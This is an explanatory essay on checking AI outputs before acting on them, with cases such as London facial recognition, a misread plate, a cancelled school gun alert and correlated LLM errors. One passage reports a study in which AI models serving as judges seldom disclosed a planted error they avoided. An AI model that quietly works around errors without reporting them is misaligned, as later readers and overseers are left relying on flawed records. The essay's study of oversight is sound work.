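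Other courts would have let her open all 156. In July 2026, the Eleventh Circuit held in *United States v. Brillhart* that Google's matching was a private search, so police could open a matched file without a warrant. The decision, as quoted in the legal blog post *CA11*, puts the Fifth and Sixth Circuits on the same side and the Second, Fourth and Ninth on the other. The judges in *Brillhart* reasoned that a person had already reviewed the original image, and that the computer only saved someone from having to confirm it again. This argument is much weaker for an AI classifier that flags a new picture, because no person has reviewed any copy of it.

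Wisconsin's highest court also ruled for the police in a case about Snapchat's scanning. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly-awaited decision, SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026) calls the decision narrow. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026) lists the defendant's request for review for the justices' conference of September 28, 2026. In *Blocker v. United States*, Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues (2026) ask the same Court whether a user who accepts a company's terms of service allows the police to search his files without a warrant. While the law is unsettled, the safest course is to get a warrant even where local courts don't require one.

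### Queensland's phone and seatbelt cameras

Roadside cameras in Queensland, Australia, photograph drivers, and AI looks for phones and unfastened seatbelts. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the count at each stage for 2024:

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments by the AI | 208.4 million | |
| Reviewed by a person at the company that runs the cameras | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
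| Reviewed by the Queensland Revenue Office | 137,000 | 5% |
| Fines issued | 114,000 | 83% |

The AI may assess one photograph for both offenses, so 208.4 million is not the number of drivers. The 114,000 includes fines that the state later withdrew.

The filter makes human review practical. If a reviewer needed ten seconds per assessment, checking every assessment would take nearly 1,600 hours a day, or about 200 people working eight-hour shifts. Checking only the 2.7 million a year that remain after filtering would take about 20 hours a day, which three people could manage. Reviewers can also take their time, because no driver is waiting and the photograph won't change.

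If Queensland had fined drivers on the AI's output alone, it could have sent out as many as 2.7 million notices, about 24 for every one it issued. That comparison is a slightly unfair measure of the software, because the company may be sending reviewers doubtful cases on purpose. The Queensland Audit Office says the large number of reviews lets people check more assessments while the AI's accuracy improves. After that review, two people at the revenue office look at each remaining case, and they rejected about 23,000 of the 137,000.

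These reviewers see the same photograph as the AI, so a wallet held like a phone could fool them too. The driver may have better evidence, such as the wallet or a passenger's account, but can use it only after the fine arrives, by contesting it in court. This is reasonable for a penalty that the state can refund, provided that contesting it is easy. The counts don't show how many fines were wrong, and publishing the number withdrawn, with reasons, would help. The transport department audits the AI's results against human assessments every week. But in Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025), the state's Auditor-General said that the department had not completed a full assessment of the system's ethical risks.

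### Live facial recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police set up cameras on busy streets and compare the faces of people walking past with a watchlist. The force's annual report on the technology covers 203 deployments in the year to September 2025. The software scanned more than three million faces and produced 2,077 alerts, ten of which the force counted as false. That is about ten alerts per deployment, so a small team can look at every one, but the person keeps walking while they do.

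The force puts its false alert rate at 0.0003%, which is the number of false alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. That rate measures how likely the cameras are to flag a passing shopper by mistake. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are false, which is ten in 2,077, or about 0.5%. That is still low, but roughly 1,500 times the published rate. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, and the force should investigate why, although ten cases are too few to measure a difference between groups precisely.

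Before stopping anyone, an officer compares the watchlist photograph with the camera's picture and the person in the street. This can catch an obvious mistake, but the officer may well take an innocent lookalike for the person on the watchlist. Independent evidence usually comes after the stop, when the person gives his name, shows a document or lets the officer scan his fingerprints. London's police can therefore check an alert properly before an arrest, but often not before a stop.

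Stopping someone to check a facial recognition match is acceptable if the stop is brief and police end it when evidence contradicts the match. Police stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, near London Bridge in February 2024 after a false match. He says he showed them several identity documents, but they still asked for his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest. By his account, the stop lasted 20 to 30 minutes.

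The force could prepare some of the evidence for the check before the cameras go on. If a watchlist entry includes the wanted man's height and the tattoo on his neck, an officer can look for both as he approaches. On the morning of the deployment, staff should also confirm that the police still want each person on the list, because the software may correctly identify someone whose case ended last week.

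### Reading the plate in *Green v. San Francisco*

An officer can check a license plate reader's output by looking at the plate on the car. One night in March 2009, a reader on a San Francisco patrol car misread the plate on Denise Green's burgundy Lexus sedan, 5SOW350, as 5SOW750. The reader's photograph was too blurred to confirm the number. An officer in the patrol car asked a dispatcher about 5SOW750, and the dispatcher confirmed that it belonged to a stolen gray GMC truck.

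The dispatcher's answer was correct, but it did not test the plate reader's result because the officer had given her the misread number. She could only confirm that a vehicle with that plate was stolen. An officer had to look at the Lexus to test the reading.

Sergeant Ja Han Kim heard the exchange on the radio, found Green's car and followed it, but did not read the full plate before stopping her. Officers pointed guns at her, ordered her to her knees and handcuffed her. In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), the Ninth Circuit reversed a ruling for the city and the officers. The court held that a jury could find the stop violated the Fourth Amendment, because Kim had not confirmed the plate and an unverified hit might not justify stopping her.

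The mismatch between a truck and a sedan should have made Kim doubt the result, but it could not clear Green by itself, because thieves sometimes put stolen plates on other cars. Reading the seven characters on her plate would have cleared her. If traffic or darkness makes the plate impossible to read, an officer can usually follow the car to the next red light and read it there. This takes a minute or two, and he can still stop the car if it is stolen.

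Kim argued that he had reasonably relied on the officers in the other car. A department can prevent this confusion by making one person responsible for the check, preferably the officer who makes the stop, because he is the last person who can catch a mistake. He should read the plate number off the stopped car to the dispatcher instead of repeating the number he heard on the radio.

### A canceled alert at Kenwood High School

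A check helps only if its result reaches the people who are about to act. On October 20, 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. Omnilert's gun-detection software, which analyzed video from the school's cameras, produced an alert.

The school district's security staff reviewed the alert, found no gun and canceled it. According to the district, the principal did not immediately realize the alert had been canceled. She reported it to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct for support. Allen said that officers arrived in about eight cars, pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him. They searched him and found no weapon.

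The software sent a picture to a person who judged it correctly, but the review did not achieve its purpose, which was to stop armed officers from confronting a boy with a bag of chips. Omnilert still said later that the process had worked as intended, and the district's superintendent said the program had done what it was supposed to do by alerting people who then took a look.

The weakness was that people could receive an alert before anyone had confirmed it, and then had to learn separately that it was false. Suppose five people receive an alert and each has an independent 95% chance of seeing the cancellation in time. The chance that all five see it is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. In nearly a quarter of false alarms, at least one person would still believe there was a gun.

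It would be safer to send the alert only to the reviewers and let them call the police if they see a weapon. If the principal needs an early warning so that she can lock the doors, her message should say that nobody has confirmed the gun, and she should have to speak to a reviewer, which might take 30 seconds, before requesting armed officers. Anyone who sees a gun in person should still call the police at once.

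### Contrary evidence on the spot in Reno

Jason Killinger, a truck driver, was at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, in September 2023 when its facial recognition software reported a 100% match between him and a man the casino had banned. Security staff detained him and called the police. According to Killinger's lawsuit, he had a valid Nevada driver's license in his own name, and a pay stub and other documents supported it. The officer, Richard Jager, suspected his ID was fake and arrested him for trespassing. Killinger spent about 11 hours in custody, and his fingerprints showed he was not the banned man.

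There was only one alert, the evidence was available immediately, and the customer wanted the officer to look at it, so none of the usual obstacles to checking applied. The officer looked, but he assumed the match was correct when he interpreted the documents. If an officer treats a license in another name as proof that the suspect has a fake license, no document can clear the suspect.

Suppose the match made it 90% likely that Killinger was the banned man. An innocent customer might produce a consistent set of documents in his own name 90% of the time. A banned trespasser might produce one equally convincing in a false name 2% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.02 divided by 0.90, or 1/45, which lowers the probability from 90% to about 17%. The officer could have lowered it further by asking the state's motor vehicle department for the photograph and description on file for that license.

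Police can guard against this by deciding beforehand what would make them let someone go. For a face match, the rule might be that a government document in another name ends the detention unless the officer finds a specific fault in the document. Conflicting with the face match would not count as a fault. If the casino thought a banned man had come back, it could also have taken the much milder step of asking him to leave.

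### Military targets

The laws of war explicitly require checking before an attack. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. Several governments have said that "feasible" means what is practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. Soldiers under fire may therefore do less checking than a headquarters choosing targets for the following week.

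Yuval Abraham (2024) reported in the Israeli magazine *+972* that intelligence officers spent about 20 seconds on each person named by an AI system called Lavender, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military disputed his account and said that its analysts have to examine targets independently. If the report is right, the check did almost nothing to show whether the system had identified the right person. Most of the people the system named wrongly were probably men too, so confirming a target's sex would have had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

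An army can also create its own shortage of time. If its analysts can properly verify ten targets a day and it buys software that lists 100 a day, verification is still feasible for ten. The other 90 can wait unless something other than the software's speed makes them urgent.

### When no check fits

If an agency can't get outside evidence before its deadline, it should first ask whether the deadline can be extended. Suppose software flags a $200-a-week benefit claim as fraudulent and payroll records take two weeks to arrive. Paying in the meantime puts $400 at risk, some of which the agency could recover. An honest claimant could lose her apartment if the payments stop. Unless nearly every flag is correct, the agency should keep paying until the records arrive.

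When waiting for a check is dangerous, a milder step may be enough in the meantime. A school can lock its doors while a reviewer looks at the live video, and an officer can follow a car without stopping it. The agency has to consider how the step could affect an innocent person, because even a temporary measure, such as suspending benefits, may do permanent harm.

An agency can also limit its use of a system to outputs it can check. A police force could accept plate alerts only when the photograph is sharp enough to read, and a benefits agency could use its fraud software only on claims for which it can get payroll records. An agency with three reviewers could cap the number of alerts at what they can handle. It also needs a rule for times when alerts arrive faster than reviewers can check them. For minor matters, an alert that nobody has reviewed in time should expire, since passing it on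 unchecked would remove the safeguard when the reviewers are busiest.

Sometimes the agency should not deploy the system. Suppose a school district's gun detector would produce 400 alerts a year, and someone carries a visible gun onto its grounds once every five years. That is about 2,000 false alerts for each real gun. Even if reviewers catch 95% of the false alerts, armed officers will confront innocent people about 100 times for each real gun, and the software might still miss the gun. If the district can't improve the review or make the response less dangerous, it should leave the detector off.

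## Making human review a separate judgement

The 95% in that example was an assumption. Reviewers may catch far fewer false alerts if the software's answer is already on the screen. A reviewer who reads "gun detected" starts looking for a gun, and a dark, blurred object in a boy's hand may persuade her. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and to look less hard for signs that it is wrong.

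A reviewer's approval is almost worthless as evidence if she approves wrong outputs nearly as often as correct ones. Suppose she approves 99% of correct outputs and 95% of wrong ones. Her approval then has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 divided by 0.95, or about 1.04, so it should barely change a detective's confidence that a match is correct.

### Experiments with faces and fingerprints

Reviewing a face search is hard even for someone the software hasn't influenced. White, Dunn and colleagues (*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, 2015) tested staff at the Australian Passport Office, who use such software to find people applying for a second passport under another name. For each applicant, the software picked the eight most similar faces from a large passport database. In half of these lists, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an older photograph of the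 applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or decide that none of the faces matched.

The 24 ordinary passport officers were right 48.1% of the time, and 48 students and members of the public were right 47.6% of the time. Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50% but never caught a fraud. Seven specialist examiners scored 69.1%. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%. Years in the job made no difference.

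The researchers put the faces in random order, so the officers can't have made these errors by deferring to the software's ranking. They were bad at telling lookalikes apart, and the software had searched more than a million photographs for lookalikes. The test was harder than some police work, because a third of the applicants were children and the photographs were often taken many years apart. The group of examiners was also small, with only seven people.

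Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured how much a supplied answer influences people's judgements. They gave 376 paid volunteers twelve difficult pairs of faces on paper and analyzed the responses of 343. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, supposedly from a computer or another person, saying "same person" or "different people". For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and the rest saw the other, so the labels gave no information about whether the faces matched.

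| What the volunteer was told | Called a matching pair the same | Called a non-matching pair the same | Likelihood ratio of "same" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 19% | 3.7 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 2.9 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 3.9 |

Average accuracy barely changed, because a "same" label made people accept more true matches as well as more false ones. The volunteers could still tell faces apart about as well as before, but they needed less resemblance to call two faces the same. This is the wrong direction for police to err in, because a face search gives the reviewer a suggested match. The shift was moderate, but the volunteers had nothing at stake, and staff who work with software that is nearly always right might defer to it more. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found a stronger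 effect when masks covered part of the face, which is worrying because part of the face is often hidden in surveillance pictures too.

The best test of professionals involved fingerprint examiners. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) added test cases to the normal work of 23 examiners without telling them. Each examiner compared 160 marks with lists of 10 or 20 prints from a computer search, for a total of 55,200 comparisons. The researchers put the true match at the top of some lists and lower down in others, and left it out of most.

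The examiners failed to identify about 27% of the true matches. The position of the true match alone did not change that figure, but examiners spent longer on the print at the top of the list, and when they compared prints quickly they were more likely to miss a match lower down. They made only 49 false identifications, or 12 after excluding probable clerical errors, and these clustered in the first two places on the list. In the 20-print lists that contained the true match, all four false identifications were of prints listed above it.

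A further experiment in the same report reordered some of the lists, and false identifications were again more common near the top. This makes it less likely that the top prints led to more errors because they were more similar to the mark. But there were only 31 false identifications, and the database held only about 3,000 sets of prints. A national database would contain closer lookalikes.

### Studies since 2025

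Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, showed 149 members of the public a robber's face beside three candidates, all presumably innocent. In one task, each candidate was randomly assigned a confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. Participants rated the face scored 98 as most like the robber's but were no more likely to pick that man as the culprit. In the other, the candidates were randomly assigned backgrounds. Among participants who picked someone, 51% chose the man with convictions for similar crimes, 26% the man who was in prison at the time, and 23% the man who had served in the Coast Guard.

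So a criminal record swayed people's choices, but a score did not. However, the two tasks used faces of different races, which may explain the difference. Many participants also paid little attention, since only 21 made fewer than two mistakes on a six-item memory check. Some who chose the prisoner may have noticed that he had been in prison but not when.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk scores, which predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. They concluded that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, partly because judges often override them. This is good evidence that not every official defers to software, but the review found little evidence on whether judges overrode the right scores. Most of these tools are also simple statistical formulas that produce a risk category, which a judge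 may find easier to reject than three pages of fluent legal reasoning.

In the largest trial with a newer kind of AI, *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan into three groups. The first got JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani law, and training in how to use it. The second got the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the course. Judges trained to use the assistant used it four times as much as those given the general course. They also shifted toward tasks such as improving or summarizing text and away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers take more work to verify. Districts with a typical share of participating judges resolved about 6% more cases, and appeals fell slightly.

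That is encouraging, but appeals are a poor measure of how many AI errors the judges caught. A losing party who doesn't know that the assistant misread a statute has no reason to appeal on that ground. The researchers would have learned more by planting a few wrong answers, though doing so in live cases would have been unacceptable.

Two smaller reports suggest how such errors get through. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) describes a Turkish enforcement office that gave a model's rent calculation priority over undisputed documents. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), experienced Polish adjudicators marked rulings that AI models had written for a qualifying exam. They said the best one, which scored 37 out of 100, "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Newer models would probably score higher, but a busy judge may also read a better-written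 ruling less carefully.

### Recording a judgment before seeing the answer

It is safer to withhold the AI's answer until the reviewer has committed to her own, because warning reviewers about automation bias is not enough. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an earlier experiment in which participants followed on-screen labels that the researchers had told them to ignore.

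In the pharmacy theft, the detective could ask a colleague who knows nothing about the case to review the candidate list, in this order:

1. The colleague studies the video frame and writes down what she can see of the thief's face, including what is too blurred to judge.
2. She compares the frame with one candidate at a time, in random order, without names, scores or criminal records. The list includes several similar faces of people who could not have committed the theft.
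3. For each face, she records "same", "different" or "cannot tell", with the features that decided it.
4. She then sees the scores. She may change an answer, but the form keeps both answers and her reason for the change.
5. The detective, who knows about the parking payment and the time card, combines the colleague's judgment with that evidence.

The first step stops the colleague from reading a candidate's features into a blurred picture. Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, describe a fingerprint unit whose examiners, for the same reason, analyze a crime-scene mark before they see the candidate's print. The unit was also considering hiding scores and shuffling the list, though they thought this needed more research.

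Without the known-innocent faces, the colleague knows that the software chose every face she sees, so hiding the scores conceals only part of its answer. The known-innocent faces also expose guessing. If four of ten faces belong to people who were in custody or dead on the day of the theft, a reviewer who picks at random has a 40% chance of choosing one of them. Stewart and Kukucka recommend including such faces, showing candidates one at a time, and reminding the reviewer that the culprit may not be on the list.

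Hiding scores withholds useful information from the reviewer, because good face software is more accurate than most people. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* concludes that software can help people spot rare mismatches, even though it can also bias them. Shuffling the candidates may also lead a reviewer to spend less time on the strongest one. Dror and Wertheim did not recommend shuffling outright, since nobody had measured whether the ranking helped examiners more than it misled them. Revealing the scores in step 4 keeps most of their value and leaves a record of how far they changed the reviewer's judgement.

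A similar objection to withholding the rest of the case is that the colleague would be right more often if she knew about the parking payment, assuming it really is evidence against Mr. R. But the detective would then count the payment twice. Suppose the odds that Mr. R. is the thief start at 1 to 39, the payment has a likelihood ratio of 6, and an uninformed face comparison has a ratio of 2. Multiplying these gives odds of 12 to 39, or a 24% chance. If the payment has already influenced the colleague, her judgement of "same" may have a combined ratio of 12. If the detective multiplies that by 6 again, the odds become 72 to 39, or a 65% chance. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a mathematical analysis by Bill Thompson which found that letting other evidence lower an examiner's threshold can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

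A form should also ask the reviewer for a reason that cites evidence other than the AI's output, such as "Payroll shows that he was off work that afternoon," which a supervisor can verify. Someone who only glanced at the match could truthfully write "I reviewed the match and agree." If the Turkish office had required its staff to list the documents that supported the rent figure, somebody would have had to write that the documents contradicted it. Reviewers will eventually find phrases that satisfy any form, so a supervisor should sometimes check the records they cite.

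Withholding the AI's answer is most useful when the reviewer must judge a resemblance or someone's credibility. It matters much less when a lawyer is checking a quotation, because she can look for the words in the opinion. In a benefits office, a manager could mix flagged claims with unflagged ones and hide the flags, but staff would then have many more files to review. To limit the extra work, the manager could do this for a sample, or only for claims where a wrong decision would stop someone's income.

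Some systems are designed so that the AI goes first. The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* quotes the American Arbitration Association's chief technology officer, who said that its AI arbitrator leads and that the human's role is to "review and validate the AI's output". An arbitrator could instead write a one-page provisional view after reading the parties' documents and before opening the draft award. This would take some of the time the system saves, but it would show whether the draft had changed the arbitrator's mind.

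### Two reviewers and Article 14(5)

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act covers systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on such an identification unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority. This requirement will apply from December 2027, as will the Act's other duties for high-risk systems.

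The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies are likely to be among the main users of these systems, so national legislatures could remove the second reviewer from many of the cases in which a mistake leads to an arrest. The Act doesn't specify what would make the rule disproportionate. A shortage of time might justify an exemption for an officer watching a crowd, but it would be a weak reason to exempt a detective reviewing a week-old video.

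The Act does not define "separately". An accompanying recital says it could be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically. A log can show when two people clicked "confirm", but not whether the second knew what the first had decided. Howard and colleagues found that volunteers followed labels just as readily whether they thought a person or a computer had supplied them. An agency should therefore hide the first reviewer's answer from the second, and let them confer only after both have recorded their answers.

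Even then, two people looking at the same match are not two sources of evidence. Suppose 200 matches are wrong, each reviewer would miss 40 of them, and police act only if both confirm. If the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 20% of 20%, or eight wrong matches. But if they miss the same 40 because those faces would fool almost anyone, the second reviewer catches none of the first's mistakes. The true figure lies between eight and 40. Howard and colleagues warn that people and software may go wrong over the same facial features, which suggests it could be well above eight.

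The agency could instead keep one reviewer and check work and travel records. If those records exposed 60% of wrong matches, regardless of how similar the faces looked, the 40 wrong matches would fall to 16. Article 14(5) does not require anyone to check such records.

### What an agreement rate hides

Agencies often report how frequently reviewers agree with the software, because the figure is easy to collect. Researchers use agreement rates too. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI's recommendations, though it also reported their accuracy.

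Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong. Careful reviewers catch 80% of the errors and miss 40. Reviewers swayed by the software catch only 30% and miss 140. They might also reject some correct outputs, perhaps because they are tired or dislike a certain kind of claim.

| | Careful reviewers | Swayed reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected | 160 | 60 |
| Correct outputs rejected by mistake | 0 | 100 |
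| Agreement with the software | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Wrong outputs that get through | 40 | 140 |

The two groups have the same agreement rate, but the second lets through more than three times as many errors. If the swayed reviewers made no mistaken rejections, their agreement rate would be 99.4%, and a manager might well take the higher figure as a sign that the software is working well.

A manager can't make human review a separate judgement by setting a rejection target, because reviewers who must reject at least 2% of outputs will find 2% to reject, whether or not those outputs are wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that researchers often measure reliance on good and bad outputs separately, because appropriate reliance means accepting the good ones and rejecting the bad ones. To measure reliance this way, the manager has to know which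 outputs are wrong.

### Planting known errors

She can know this for outputs she has planted herself. Dror and Wertheim's experiment shows that outputs can be planted in ordinary casework, and White and colleagues suggest inserting known matches into candidate lists at work to measure operators' errors.

Suppose she mixes 50 wrong outputs into the 10,000. If the reviewers catch 40 of the 50, their true catch rate is probably between 67% and 89%. If they catch 15, it is probably between 19% and 44%. Fifty is therefore enough to tell the careful group from the swayed one, but ten would be too few to measure either rate well.

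The result also lets her estimate how many real errors got through. If the reviewers rejected 160 outputs that later proved wrong and caught 80% of the planted errors, there were probably about 200 real errors (160 / 0.8), so about 40 got through. If they had rejected only 60 such outputs and caught 30% of the planted errors, the estimate would still be 200, but about 140 would have got through.

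This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. Any reviewer would reject a photograph of a woman planted as a match for a bearded man, so rejecting it wouldn't show that they can catch real errors. The best material is the system's own past mistakes, such as a false match that fingerprints later disproved, with the names and case details changed. Noyes and Moreton, in *Written evidence (NTL0026)*, told a committee of the UK Parliament in 2021 that police should test both software and operators on realistic images. They added that testers must know for certain whether the images show the same person, and that another human's opinion is not enough to establish this.

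The errors should also be rare. Half of the lists in the passport test contained the applicant, whereas real fraud may occur in one application in 400, and people tend to miss things they seldom see. Adding 50 errors to 10,000 outputs raises the error rate only from 2% to about 2.5%, so reviewers are unlikely to become more alert. Reviewers can know that tests happen, as long as they don't know which outputs are tests.

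The manager should also plant some correct outputs that look doubtful, because otherwise a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything. She should record whether the reviewer identified each mistake or only avoided repeating it. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) tested AI models in the role of judge. A planted error by counsel reached only 2.9% of the rulings, but under ordinary instructions the models openly corrected it in just 9%. The study tested models, not people, but a human reviewer could also avoid an error without telling anyone, and the next person to read the file might rely on it.

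Above all, a planted output must never reach anybody who could act on it. The system should remove it as soon as the reviewer has decided. At Kenwood High School, a canceled alert still brought armed police, so a school should run such tests on a copy of the system that cannot send alerts.

### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveys 41 such policies and argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, so the rules give a false sense of security. The rules help agencies justify flawed tools, and they let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for errors by blaming the person who was supposed to catch them.

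Later evidence supports part of this. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to judge the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants thought decisions by an algorithm alone were less fair than decisions by a human. Giving a human the final say removed that difference, though only partly in some groups, even when the human barely scrutinized the recommendation. An agency could therefore gain public trust by adding a reviewer who catches almost no errors.

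Review can work if an agency chooses the right people and gives them a task they can do. White and colleagues' specialist examiners picked fewer wrong faces than everyone else but overlooked the applicant about as often. That makes them well suited to preventing false arrests but less useful for finding passport fraud. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* proposes using tests to choose the staff who review candidate lists, which makes sense when ability varies so much and experience doesn't improve it. A second review can also be worthwhile. In Queensland, revenue staff rejected thousands of roadside camera cases that an earlier human review had passed.

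Green is right to criticize rules that require a reviewer without requiring evidence that the reviewer catches errors. He proposes that before adopting a tool, an agency should have to justify using it at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both to public review. A planted-error test could supply much of the evidence about oversight. Suppose an agency decides that it can tolerate no more than 50 wrong outputs in 10,000. The careful reviewers, who leave 40, would meet that limit. With the swayed reviewers, the agency would have to cut the software's own errors from 200 to about 70 or change how people review its outputs. It should not switch the system on until it has done one or the other.

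## Checking one system with another

An agency whose reviewers miss too many errors might have a second program check the first, which usually costs less than hiring people. This works only if the second program tends to be right when the first is wrong.

Suppose two tools answer the same yes-or-no question, such as whether a claimant hid income, and each is wrong in 5% of cases. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in 5% of 5%, or 0.25% of cases. If the second tool instead repeats the first's error 60% of the time, both will be wrong in 3% of cases, which is twelve times as often. For 10,000 claims, that gives:

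| | Unrelated errors | Second tool repeats 60% of the first's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 9,025 | 9,300 |
| Tools disagree | 950 | 400 |
| Both wrong | 25 | 300 |
| Agreement rate | 90.5% | 96% |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 0.3% | 3.1% |

When two tools agree, the chance that the first is wrong falls from 5% to 0.3% if their errors are unrelated, but only to 3.1% if they share errors. Tools that share errors also agree more often, so an agency that chose the pair with the higher agreement rate would get the worse check.

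Disagreement is much more informative than agreement. In the last column, the first tool is wrong in 200 of the 400 disagreements, so a disagreement raises the chance that it is wrong from 5% to 50%. The second tool disagrees with 40% of the first tool's wrong answers and about 2% of its right ones, so disagreement favors an error by a likelihood ratio of 19. It agrees with about 98% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, so agreement favors a correct answer by a ratio of only 1.6.

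### Why programs fail together

Two programs may share errors because they receive the same input, such as a transcript with a misheard word. They may also have been trained on the same outdated legal textbook, or both may classify any regular bank deposit as a wage. One company's product may be another company's model under a new name.

Engineers once hoped to avoid shared errors by having separate teams write the same program. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working separately, 27 programmers at two universities wrote software to decide, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random test cases, the programs were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The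 programmers had all worked from the same specification and found the same parts of it hard.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They tested 48 programs, written in three programming languages with models from several companies. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many made the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

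Ron and colleagues still recommend using several programs, because letting three of them vote reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one bad program caused more than half the failures, and any two good programs could outvote it. Without that program, the average would have been about 173 before voting. Voting worked well against errors peculiar to one program but much less well against the shared mistake. Nearly a third of the possible groups of three still failed on some cases.

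### Asking a second language model

People who use chatbots for legal advice sometimes check one model's answer with another. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, found that a minority of 153 accounts on Reddit described doing this, and most mentioned no check. Comparing models is better than not checking, but different models often make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, their answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks among the wrong options. When the wrong answers differ, the user can at least see that there is a problem. The 60% in the benefits example is a different measure, the chance that the second tool is wrong when the first is.

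Switching to another company's model may not help much. On the questions Kim and colleagues studied, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about two percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs from different companies. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. An agency should therefore ask both vendors which underlying models they use.

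Newer models also share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses to a prompt. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. At an error rate of about 8%, that means when one model was wrong, another was also wrong about 60% of the time. The assumption in the benefits example is therefore realistic for this task, though nobody knows whether it holds for fraud claims. A majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than a single model.

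Researchers often express the loss as an effective number of independent judges. If *n* models have an average error correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, the effective number is:

*n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, so together they provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues caution that the formula behind the 2.2 figure measures lost statistical information and doesn't predict how accurate a vote will be.

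If an answer key is wrong, every model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so some apparent shared errors could be mistakes in the key. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined this for numerical estimates. Its audit found that 5.5% of the questions might have a faulty answer, but removing them made little difference. A second model is a better check than asking the same model again, because error correlations ranged from 0.37 to 0.60 between different small models and from 0.73 to 0.91 when the same model answered twice.

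A model's consistency can be especially misleading. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, an older model, on difficult science questions, repeating each question 50 times. When at least 80% of the answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

In the test closest to legal work, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions without letting them search the internet. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, against 90.5% for the best model. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, so it could help a lawyer who doesn't know which model is best. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is therefore too strong.

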